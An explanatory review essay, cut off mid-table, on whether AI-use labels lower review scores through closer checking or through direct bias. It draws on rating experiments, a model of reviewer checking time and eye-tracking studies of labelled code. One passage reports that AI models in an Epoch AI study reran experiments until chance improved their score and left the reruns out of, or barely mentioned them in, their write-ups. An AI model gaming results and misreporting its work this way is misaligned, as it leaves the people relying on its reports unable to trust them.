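# Heavier Scrutiny of AI-Labelled Work as a Cause of Lower Review Scores

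## Two ways an AI label can lower a review score

In peer review, experts look for faults in a piece of work and score it, usually before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Reviewers increasingly know whether AI was used in the work they are reading. From 2027, every submission to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, must include a section on how its authors used AI (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*). Experiments on essays, news and fiction suggest that this kind of information often lowers a text's rating, but the reason is much less clear.

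Suppose an editor sends the same paper to two reviewers, telling the first that an AI wrote it and the second nothing about the author. The first gives it 5 out of 10 and the second gives it 6.5. The first reviewer may be prejudiced against AI, or may have spent twice as long on the paper, looked up the references, redone the arithmetic and found errors that the second reviewer missed.

An *AI label* is a statement to the reviewer that an AI made or helped make the work, whether or not this is true. A *blind rating* is one that a reviewer gives without information about who or what made the work. The *score gap* is the average score of work without an AI label minus the average score of the same or matched work with one, so a positive gap means that the label lowers scores. The gap compares averages because two reviewers will often disagree even when the work has no label. Leysen and colleagues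 cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, another machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed 882 submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

A label can produce a score gap along two paths:

- Scrutiny path: AI label → more effort → more errors found → lower score
- Direct path: AI label → lower score

The *scrutiny path* is the part of the label's effect that comes from the reviewer checking more closely and finding more errors. The *direct path* is the part that lowers the score without changing the errors found. Dislike of AI belongs on the direct path, and so does severity, where a reviewer finds the same errors as everyone else but takes more points off for each.

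Heavier scrutiny of AI-labelled work lowers a review score only if each step leads to the next. A reviewer can notice the label but read no longer than usual, read for an extra hour but find nothing new, or find three more typos but not lower the score for them.

Heavier scrutiny can lower a score because readers almost never find every error in a text. Changing the label doesn't change how many errors the text contains, but the number a reader finds depends on how hard they look. Suppose a paper contains ten errors, and each reviewer starts from 8 points and subtracts points for the errors they find. The *penalty per error* is the number of points a reviewer subtracts for each one.

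| Reviewer | Errors found | Price of an error | Points off for the label itself | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Informed, checks harder | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Informed, more severe about each error | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Informed, dislikes AI work | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The three informed reviewers all give a 5, so an editor who sees only the scores cannot tell which of them wrote the report. A lower score for the same text therefore does not by itself prove prejudice. If reviewers were randomly assigned to see the label or not, and the groups were large enough, the gap does prove that the label lowered the scores, but not how.

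Whether a journal should hide the label from reviewers depends on which path causes the gap. If it is the direct path, hiding the label removes an unfair penalty. If it is the scrutiny path, the lower score may be the more accurate one, and hiding the label would let errors through. Authors who disclose could still complain that their work is checked more closely than everyone else's. The effect on good work also differs between the paths. Closer checking does not lower the score of a paper without errors unless the reviewer starts reporting faults that are not there, but dislike of the label can lower it as much as it lowers a sloppy paper's score.

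### Ratings of essays, news and fiction

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment from when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers collected 407 short essays and stories from paid online workers. Some worked alone, some had ChatGPT polish their text, and some revised a draft written by ChatGPT. Another 786 people each rated six of the pieces from one to five stars. About half of the raters first learned how the author had used ChatGPT, and the rest were told nothing about it.

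When ChatGPT had written the draft, disclosing this lowered the average rating of both essays and stories (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries). When ChatGPT had only edited the text, disclosure lowered the ratings of stories (p = 0.011) but did not significantly lower those of essays. The drops were less than one star. With disclosure, raters who knew little about ChatGPT scored essays it had drafted 0.39 stars lower and stories it had drafted 0.28 stars lower. For raters with high confidence in their own writing, the drops were 0.32 and 0.26 stars.

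Li and colleagues suspect that raters give writers less credit for work a machine did, or expect more from a text written with a machine's help. Neither explanation requires raters to find more errors, so both belong to the direct path. Other results are consistent with either path. Disclosing that ChatGPT had drafted an essay also lowered its ratings for grammar and vocabulary. A suspicious rater might reread the sentences and catch slips, or might just mark everything down. Ratings of the same essay also varied more once raters knew that ChatGPT had drafted it (p = 0.004), which would happen if only some raters began to check for errors, or if raters differ in how much they mind AI writing. The raters justified each score in a few sentences, but Li and colleagues analysed the scores and rankings, not the faults the raters named.

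The label in that experiment was true, but Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a false one in *Penalizing Transparency?*. They showed 1,970 people the same human-written health news article, and a randomly chosen group also saw a line stating that it "was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools". Participants rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and quality, and how likely they were to share it, on seven-point scales. The label lowered the ratings by less than 0.15 points (p = 0.021). The comparison ratings were not strictly blind, because everyone also saw an author's photo and biography, which the researchers varied by race and gender. The penalty did not differ significantly between these author groups.

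Before rating, participants had to pick out evidence and recommendations from each paragraph, which disguised the purpose of the study. This task probably made people read with similar care whether or not they had seen the AI line. If so, heavier scrutiny had little chance to lower the scores of labelled work, yet a small gap still appeared. This only hints that the other path was responsible, because the published results contain no measure of how closely anyone read. The gap may also underestimate the label's effect, because only 78.8% of participants correctly recalled whether they had seen an AI disclosure.

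By far the largest body of evidence concerns creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*), Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, all preregistered, meaning that the plans were filed before the data were collected. Participants typically read one poem or story by ChatGPT and were told that it was written either by an AI or by a person, such as "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a page from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

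The *Online Appendix* by Raj, Berg and Seamans reports an experiment with 2,753 people in which stories told in the third person received an average quality rating of 5.42 out of 7 with a human label and 5.21 with an AI label. Raj and colleagues tried to shrink the penalty by changing the characters, describing the AI in human terms and presenting it as a tool used by a person, but nothing worked reliably. Results varied between experiments, and in one with 864 people, the label had no significant effect on how appealing readers found the text when the AI was not described in human terms (p = 0.264).

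Their last experiment is the most informative about the two paths. They took five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, and told some of the 1,572 participants that an AI had written the story or helped to write it. Ratings of the stories' appeal fell by 0.393 points when participants were told that the AI was the author and by 0.390 when they were told it had helped. Prize-winning stories presumably have fewer flaws for a suspicious reader to find, so if scrutiny were the only path, the gap should be small. But fiction has no agreed list of errors, and a reader who expects machine prose can still find clichés in a prize-winning story.

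Raj and colleagues explain the penalty by perceived authenticity. In every experiment where they asked about it, the AI label made the writing seem less authentic, and the label's effect on the ratings was no longer significant once they held authenticity constant. This fits the direct path but is limited evidence for it, because in the experiment with 2,753 people, the same thing happened when they held constant how human or how meaningful the story seemed. When they held perceived effort constant, stories with the AI label were rated higher. Since several overlapping impressions can each account for the gap, it is hard to single one out. Spotting a real flaw might also lower all of them at once. They recorded reading time too, as a sign of engagement, but the mechanisms in their summary are all perceptions.

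*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller experiment, found no significant differences in how readers rated stories shown with a human author's name, an AI author's name or no author line. Each participant read one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. Of 300 participants, 254 remembered the author line correctly and passed a question about the story. On a seven-point index, these 254 gave the stories an average of 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

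This does not contradict the larger experiments. With 254 people in three groups, Todasco and Cesare could expect to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, and the difference of 0.20 they found between the human and AI labels is almost the same as the 0.21 in the example from Raj and colleagues. More interestingly, the AI-labelled stories scored 0.15 points above the unlabelled ones, even though they scored 0.20 below the human-labelled ones. Both differences may be noise, but they show how much a score gap can depend on what the comparison group believed. Readers certainly noticed the AI label, because they guessed that the story had taken 6 minutes to write under that label and 148 minutes under the human label, but they rated it about the same.

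These experiments measure only how the label changes the score. None compared the errors readers found with a known list of errors in the text, so none can show how much of the score gap comes from each path. Readers also had little to check. Half of Todasco and Cesare's participants finished the whole study in about five minutes, and a 200-word story has no references to look up or code to run, while a research paper has plenty of both. It would therefore be risky to infer from these experiments that closer checking matters little in research review.

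### Ratings of research papers

There is little evidence on research papers. In November 2026, Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They cite an analysis of real peer review by Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in which human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers containing text that a detector attributed to a language model, but not to strong papers with such text. This roughly fits the scrutiny path, since weak papers have more errors to find. But machine-written text is not an AI label, and weak papers with such text may be worse than other weak papers regardless of how closely reviewers read them.

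The closest experiment with human readers used only abstracts. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 people with machine-learning expertise and showed them abstracts in three versions: the original, one that a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote from the full paper, and the original edited by that model. Some readers learned which version they were reading. The others had to guess and did no better than chance.

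Disclosure raised average trust in the abstracts, which readers rated on a scale from −2 to +2. For the edited abstracts, it was 0.28 among readers who had to guess and 0.83 among readers who knew. For the human originals it was 0.38 and 0.78, and for the fully AI-written abstracts 0.51 and 0.54. An honest AI label therefore did not lower trust in absolute terms, but the AI-written abstracts went from 0.14 ahead of the human originals to 0.23 behind. With so few readers, that change could easily be chance. The guessing group is also an odd baseline, because its readers rated the abstracts blind but were looking for signs of AI, which may have made them harsher on everything.

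In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, each reader answered detailed questions about one version of an abstract, then saw all three versions and picked a favourite. Readers chose the version they had already examined only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, whether or not they knew who had written each version. Akpinar and colleagues suggest an "over-scrutiny penalty", in which the longer look exposed weaknesses that readers had less chance to notice in the other versions. If that is right, close examination can lower a text's standing without any AI label. Alternatively, readers may just have preferred a version they had not spent several minutes answering questions about.

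The available ratings of whole papers that differ only in their AI label come from AI reviewers. Leysen and colleagues replaced the text of the AI-use section in 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and had six AI models rate the results from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews. All six models gave lower average ratings with a statement that AI had done all the work than with a statement that no AI had been used. The drops ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points. Three models also gave significantly lower ratings with a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference.

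Most of this penalty looks direct. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points for an AI author when it gave a rating straight away, typically with no reasoning beforehand, and only 0.51 when it had to write a review first. Writing a review also reduced the penalty for three of the other four language models, though less sharply, and slightly increased it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.42 to 0.47. A penalty that tends to be largest when the reviewer does the least work is hard to attribute to closer checking. Leysen and colleagues similarly complain that their AI reviewers doubted the work without checking the code or the data, as a doubtful reviewer should. However, they compared only ratings and did not count the faults listed in the written reviews. A human reviewer with the same doubts could also open the code and run it, which these models could not do.

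## Why a reviewer might check AI-labelled work harder, or not at all

An AI label can make a reviewer more suspicious of a paper, but suspicion does not always lead to more checking. One reviewer may check the paper line by line, while another, with six more to review, may decide it isn't worth the time.

Members of the public, at least, seem to be suspicious of AI-assisted research. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) with 402 lay participants in the United States. The participants expected less accurate and lower-quality work from a researcher who delegated part of a project to a language model than from one who delegated it to a PhD student.

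### How long to check

Suppose a reviewer decides in advance to check a paper for t minutes. The best choice of t depends on four quantities:

- q is the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the paper contains a serious error.
- λ is the speed of checking. At λ = 0.05, each minute has about a 5% chance of revealing an error that the reviewer has not yet found.
- L is the loss from missing a serious error.
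- c is the cost of one minute of the reviewer's time.

If there is an error, the reviewer finds it within t minutes with probability 1 − exp(−λt). The early minutes do most of the work, because later ones help only if the error is still hidden. The total expected cost is the risk of missing an error plus the time spent:

expected cost = qL · exp(−λt) + ct

One more minute reduces the expected loss by qLλ · exp(−λt) and costs c. The reviewer should stop when the two are equal, which gives the best checking time:

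t* = ln(qLλ/c) / λ

When qLλ is below c, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best choice is not to check at all.

With λ = 0.05, L = 200 and c = 1, a reviewer who sees a 20% chance of a serious error (q = 20%) should check for about 14 minutes, which finds an existing error half the time. If an AI label raises q to 40%, the reviewer should check for about 28 minutes, which finds an existing error 75% of the time. But checking is worthwhile only when q is above 10%, so a reviewer still shouldn't check if a label doubles q from 4% to 8%.

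At the best checking time, the chance that a paper has a serious error and the reviewer misses it is 10% whether q is 20% or 40%, because the extra checking exactly offsets the extra risk. But if the suspicion is wrong and labelled papers have errors 20% of the time, like the others, the reviewer misses an error in 5% of labelled papers and 10% of unlabelled ones.

A label can also change the other quantities. If a reviewer finds machine prose so tedious that c doubles to 2, the best time at q = 0.4 falls back to 14 minutes. This reviewer is twice as suspicious but reads for just as long as before. The label may therefore have changed what a reviewer thought of the paper even if the reading time stayed the same.

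For reference lists, most reviewers may be below the threshold. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in the age of language models, includes a survey of 30 reviewers, in which 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. A reviewer who has never considered the possibility has a q near zero for this kind of error. An AI label could have a large effect here because it might prompt a check that would otherwise not happen.

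### Rejecting a paper unread

So far the reviewer could only decide how long to check. In practice, a reviewer can also reject the paper without reading it, which saves time but sometimes throws away sound work. Suppose that rejecting a sound paper carries a loss of 200, the same as missing a serious error, and that a reviewer who does check never rejects a sound paper by mistake. Rejecting unread then has an expected loss of 200 × (1 − q).

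| Suspected chance of a serious error (q) | Best checking time | Expected cost of that choice | Expected cost of rejecting unread | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 minutes | 10 | 190 | Accept unchecked |
| 20% | 14 minutes | 34 | 160 | Check |
| 40% | 28 minutes | 48 | 120 | Check |
| 60% | 36 minutes | 56 | 80 | Check |
| 80% | 42 minutes | 62 | 40 | Reject unread |

The switch comes at a q of about 70%. Just below that, the reviewer spends 39 minutes on the paper, and just above it, none. If the penalty for losing a sound paper is only 100, perhaps because the conference has thousands of others to choose from, the switch comes at about 49%. A label can therefore make a reviewer spend more time on one paper and none on another. These effects could cancel out across many papers, so an experimenter who looked only at average reading time might wrongly conclude that the label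 did nothing.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, gives readers the same three options: ignore a paper, put effort into verifying it, or trust it unchecked, as programmers do when they merge an AI agent's code without reviewing it. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Verification is worthwhile only for authors of middling reputation, because readers can ignore a paper that is almost certainly wrong and trust one that is almost certainly right.

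Kuhle illustrates the model with a correct result worth 1 and an incorrect one that does damage of 2. If verifying a paper takes effort equivalent to 0.5, readers verify papers by authors with reputations between 0.5 and 0.75. Kuhle's model contains no AI labels, but suppose a label lowers an author's perceived reputation by 0.15. An established author drops from 0.85 to 0.70, so readers check a paper they would have trusted. A newcomer drops from 0.60 to 0.45, so readers ignore a paper they would have checked. If this is right, heavier scrutiny is mostly a problem for well-known authors, while papers by unknown authors go unread.

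Kuhle's main concern is what happens as AI makes papers easier to write. More papers compete for the same readers, checking any one paper means giving up more by leaving others unread, and the range of authors worth checking shrinks from both ends. This argument is theoretical and has no data on how long anyone reads. Something close to ignoring papers outright has happened, though. Kuhle notes that in October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. The rule applies whether or not an author used AI, so it also burdens careful authors who write without it.

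### Unequal attention in housing and hiring

Economists have observed both more and less checking outside peer review. For *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) sent applications from fictitious people to landlords and employers and recorded how much of the available information each recipient opened. When an applicant's name suggested a negatively stereotyped minority, employers put less effort into reading the CV, while landlords looked up more information about the applicant.

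Information is most valuable when the decision is close. A landlord who accepts most applicants will probably say yes to someone from the majority anyway, so looks more carefully at someone who seems doubtful. An employer who rejects almost everyone reads the most promising CVs and skips the rest.

*Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the study, reports figures for the Czech Republic. Landlords opened the personal website of 41% of applicants with minority names and 33% of those with majority names. Employers opened the CVs of 47.5% of applicants with Asian names and 63.3% of those with majority names. The theory did not fit employers' treatment of applicants with Roma names, who received fewer interview invitations than majority applicants but had their CVs opened about as often.

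Bartoš and colleagues list review at leading journals among the selective markets, where a bad first impression should reduce attention. By this logic, an AI label should reduce reading at a journal that rejects nearly everything and increase it at a workshop that accepts most submissions. But this reasoning probably describes editors better than reviewers. An editor can reject a paper after glancing at the first page, much as an employer can delete an email, but a reviewer who has agreed to write a report has to say something about the paper.

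The landlords' responses also show that extra attention can help the person who receives it. When minority applicants added a sentence saying they had a college degree and a steady job, their invitation rate rose by 15 percentage points. The same sentence made no difference for majority applicants, whose rate stayed at 78%. A reviewer who expects an AI-labelled paper to be rubbish could open the code, find that it works and raise the score. The checking-time model leaves this out because it counts only errors.

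Closer checking can also perpetuate itself. In the model in *The Boss Is Watching* (Cavounidis, Lang and Weinstein, 2023), a firm can pay to monitor a new worker and learns at a constant rate λ whether the worker suits the job, just as the reviewer finds errors at a constant rate. As in Kuhle's model, monitoring is worth the money only when the firm is unsure. Firms monitor Black workers but not White ones, and they fire the monitored workers who turn out to be poor matches. These workers look for new jobs without revealing why they left, which lowers the average quality of Black job-seekers and gives the next employer a reason to monitor. In an earlier model with the same cycle, from Cavounidis and Lang's *Discrimination and Worker Evaluation*, discrimination can persist even if Black workers are more productive than White workers.

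American employment data support some of this. Cavounidis and colleagues found that Black workers were more likely to be laid off early in a job and that the gap narrowed with seniority, as expected if employers monitor workers at the start. They also found some evidence that Black workers with no more than a high school education were supervised more closely.

Something similar could happen in peer review. Suppose that 40% of papers have a serious error whether or not they carry an AI label, and that reviewers find 75% of the errors in labelled papers but 50% in the others. Reviewers will then report errors in 30% of labelled papers and 20% of unlabelled ones. An editor who relies on these reports will conclude that AI-labelled work is worse and tell reviewers to check it even more carefully, even though serious errors are equally common in both groups.

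### Checking because you want to find something

Some reviewers may check harder because they dislike the idea that AI can do good research, not because they think errors are likely. Psychologists call this *motivated scepticism*, the tendency to examine evidence more critically when you don't want to believe its conclusion.

Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, had students test their saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they had an enzyme deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. Those who believed they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and more often repeated the test. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, asked people to judge arguments on issues such as the death penalty. Participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their views,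 raised more objections to them and rated them as weaker.

Neither experiment involved AI, and a medical result about yourself is more personal than a stranger's paper. But the behaviour they showed is what the scrutiny path requires. Prejudice and closer checking also aren't always competing explanations, because a reviewer's dislike of AI can prompt the checking that finds real errors.

Reading time alone can't distinguish dislike from suspicion. If a hostile reviewer cares twice as much about catching an error in AI work, L rises from 200 to 400, and the best checking time at q = 0.2 goes from 14 to 28 minutes, just as it would if q doubled instead. A better test would give reviewers good evidence that a particular AI system rarely makes serious errors. Suspicious reviewers should then check less, while hostile ones would have little reason to change. Hostile reviewers may also be quicker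 to count a debatable choice as an error, so the faults they report need checking too.

### Is the extra suspicion justified?

Human research is an imperfect baseline. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites large projects that reproduced only 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A failed replication does not always mean the original paper contained an error, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) looked for errors directly. An AI checker examined 2,500 papers published at leading machine-learning venues and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, mostly in formulas and text. Presumably few of these were serious enough to discredit a paper.

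Fabricated references are the easiest errors to count, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references always fail to match a database because of typos or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since before ChatGPT. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.27 in the journal articles of PubMed Central and 1.91 on SSRN, a server for social science papers. On arXiv, where the researchers also measured signs of AI writing, papers with more of these signs had higher rates of unmatched references.

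These fabricated references usually appeared one or two to a paper, among many real ones, so a reviewer who looks up three at random will probably miss them. Reviewers do seem to miss them. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after publication.

An audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues used a different method and found the same trend. The share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that Topaz and colleagues name possible sources besides AI, including deliberate misconduct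 and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers.

Fabricated references are much more common when AI does most of the work. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that required an AI as the main author of every paper. An automatic checker flagged at least one reference as a possible fabrication in about 56% of the 253 complete submissions. Some of those flags were probably mistakes, but mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 56% of papers and one in 277.

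A fake reference suggests that nobody read the paper carefully before submitting it, though it does not make the results wrong. Papers that arXiv moderators rejected had fabricated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers, even though moderators do not routinely check reference lists. Fake references therefore seem to accompany other problems, so a reviewer who finds one has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of the paper.

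The largest human review for errors in the research itself is in *FARS*. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help, and volunteer reviewers read 140 of them with access to the code, logs and raw data. Their instructions were not to assume good faith and to look for invented citations, unverifiable results and six other kinds of problem. They reported such problems in 39 papers (27.9%), most of which they also rated poorly. That rate is worrying, but nobody audited human-written papers in the same way, so some of it may reflect how hard the reviewers looked.

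In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study by Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) found errors in work by AI models that a casual reader would have missed. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

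In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), AI agents spent six days on each of two research questions from unpublished papers. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' paper on the same question. The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, but the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from them.

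Both reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and both had already answered the same question in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. But AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers listed many of the same faults, so the human reviewers are less likely to have imagined them. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that blind review reduces the scrutiny each paper gets, because a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may not be able to tell whether a result is right.

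Newer models have come out since these studies. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

A higher q therefore looks reasonable for papers that an AI researched and wrote mostly by itself. The case is much weaker for the many papers where AI only polished the English or helped with some code. A reviewer can also infer less from a missing label than it might seem, because many authors do not disclose their use of AI. *When disclosure rules are not enough* reports that disclosures are still rare in published articles, even though most journals have a policy on AI use. Unlabelled papers therefore include plenty of AI-assisted work, some of it by authors less careful than those who disclose. None of these studies applied the same checks to papers with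 and without an AI label, so the example in which q doubles from 20% to 40% is only an illustration.

### When checking gets cheaper

A reviewer who suspects an error gains little from that suspicion without a way to find it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues (2026), who tested how well audits detect hidden flaws in the methods of AI-made research. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. With the files from the research process, accuracy rose to 81.5%. In the checking-time model, having only the manuscript means a very low λ. If λ is 0.01 instead of 0.05, a reviewer with q = 0.4 should not look for the error at all.

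Mathematics is at the other extreme, because authors can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. The reviewer still has to read the definitions and check that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim, but no longer has to follow the argument line by line. If this raises λ to 0.5, the best checking time at q = 0.2 is 6 minutes, and the reviewer finds an existing error 95% of the time. At q = 0.4, the best time is about 7 minutes, and the reviewer finds an existing error 97.5% of the time. Doubling the suspicion adds less than two minutes and hardly changes what the reviewer finds, so an AI label can do little to lower the score through heavier scrutiny.

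Most research has no equivalent of a formal proof, but AI tools are making other checks easier too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Human reviewers in the controlled trials cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found between a quarter and a third of the errors in the papers they were given. The comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different and Litvak did not count false positives.

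Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR hired the detection company GPTZero to look for fabricated citations in its submissions. According to The Decoder, both ICLR and NeurIPS treat such citations as grounds for rejection. If GPTZero's software screens every submission, an AI label no longer affects whether the references are checked.

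## Reading time and eye movements under an AI label

In the checking-time model, reviewers spend every extra minute looking for errors. A real reviewer might instead reread a confusing sentence or wonder which parts the AI wrote. Several experiments have measured how long people look at AI-labelled work, but the work was code, news, social media posts or pictures rather than research papers.

### What time and gaze can show

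Total review time runs from when a reviewer opens the work to when they submit a decision. Researchers can record it easily, but it includes time the reviewer spends typing comments or distracted, and it doesn't show which parts they read closely.

An eye tracker is a camera that follows where a person looks on a screen. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*) and then jump to another (a *saccade*). *Fixation time* is the total time the eyes rest on a region, such as a paragraph of a paper or a function in a program, and researchers use it to measure how long someone processed that region. *Saccade length* is the distance of a jump, usually in pixels.

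People can look at something more often without looking at it for longer. For example, 20 fixations of 300 milliseconds and 24 fixations of 250 milliseconds both take six seconds. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), participants made more fixations on faces with a label about whether AI had made them, but each fixation was shorter, so the total time did not increase.

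Fixation time also can't distinguish care from confusion. A reviewer may stare at an equation because they are checking it or because they don't understand the symbols. Short saccades usually indicate close reading, and long ones skimming. But someone who reads a passage line by line twice doubles their fixation time without changing their average saccade length.

Reviewers do much of their checking of research papers outside the manuscript. A reviewer who opens a cited article or runs the code stops looking at the manuscript, so heavier checking could even reduce fixation time on it.

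### Longer looks at labelled code

For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. The participants had an average of seven years' experience. The files averaged 77 lines and came from two popular open-source projects. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed.

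The researchers chose seven pieces of code, ranging from a couple of lines to whole functions, and labelled some as the output of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels, so some participants saw a piece with a label and others saw it without one. The rotation matters because AI-written text can itself change how people read. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes one study in which readers made shorter fixations on AI-generated literary passages than on human ones, and another in which viewers made longer fixations on AI-generated subtitles than on professional translations.

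Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had a label. The estimated increase in expected fixation time was about 39%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. On the log scale, the estimate was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.56. These figures describe the general effect, before the statistical model adjusts for each piece of code.

The increase was larger for more complex code. Participants looked at a six-line piece with nested conditions for about 15 seconds without a label and 5 seconds longer with one, an increase of a third. They looked at a 25-line piece for about 25 seconds without a label and 15 seconds longer with one, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference for code that participants read quickly. The estimates for individual pieces are very uncertain, partly because people read at different speeds.

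In interviews afterwards, some participants said that when AI-written code was complex, their first thought was that the complexity was unnecessary. One game developer would assume that a human who wrote strange code had a reason for it, but would not assume the same of an AI. If other reviewers think this way, a label will matter most where the work is hardest to follow.

Saccade length hardly changed (effect 0.01, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.10), and the average jump was roughly 85 to 110 pixels with or without a label. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. The data don't quite support this, because a second careful reading can't be detected from saccade length and might well catch an error that the first one missed.

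Of the 32 participants, 20 said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and poor style, so they focused on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on whether the logic was right. Two reviewers could therefore spend the same extra time on labelled code and find different errors.

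Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files only to make the reviews realistic, and did not score how many faults participants found. They also said they would not assess performance, which may have made participants less careful. They analysed the gaze data and interviews, but not the decisions to approve the code or request changes. The experiment is good evidence for the first step of the scrutiny path, from label to effort, but it did not test whether the effort led reviewers to find more errors or make harsher decisions.

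The researchers analysed fixation time only for the seven chosen pieces, so participants may also have spent longer on the labelled code by rushing the code around it. The comparison was not blind either, because participants had learned that their imaginary company required a label on all AI-generated code and so had reason to believe that a person had written the rest.

### Whether the prompt explains the extra time

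The label named an AI tool, gave a date and showed the *prompt*, the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers also highlighted the whole labelled section on the screen. The unlabelled version had no prompt or highlighting. In the interviews, 14 participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet, seven used it to understand what the code did, and two did both.

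The six-line piece that participants looked at for 5 seconds longer had a prompt of about 14 words, which takes about 3.5 seconds to read at four words per second. Reading the prompt once could therefore account for most of the increase, if Khojah and colleagues counted looking at the label as looking at the code. They do not report whether they did, although their line counts seem to leave the label out.

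If the reading times had included reading the label, every labelled piece should have gained a few seconds, but the shortest pieces gained almost nothing. Reading the label once would also take much less than the 15 extra seconds spent on the 25-line piece.

Comparing the code with the prompt is harder to rule out as an explanation for the extra time. It adds time on the code itself, and probably adds more when the code is complex. Participants who treated the prompt as a requirement did look back and forth between the two. But if the 14 prompt users accounted for the whole average increase of 15 seconds, each would have needed about 34 extra seconds on a piece that normally took 25. The prompt probably explains some of the extra time, but not all of it.

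A better control would put the same amount of information above the unlabelled code, with the same highlighting, but name a programmer instead of the AI tool and describe the task instead of giving the prompt. The problem is smaller for research papers, because an AI-use statement doesn't normally give a prompt for each passage. For the same reason, some of the effect in Khojah and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to papers.

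### Earlier experiments on machine-labelled code

Two experiments from 2020 found that reviewers did not spend longer on work labelled as machine-made. Both predate today's AI coding tools, and the supposed machine authors were automated repair programs, which generate fixes for bugs.

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (2020), Huang, Leach and colleagues had computer science students review 60 real code changes while lying in a brain scanner. Before each change, the students saw a picture of its supposed author, who was a man, a woman or a computer. Two groups saw the same changes attributed to different authors. The results below come from 36 students.

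| Supposed author | Average review time | Changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
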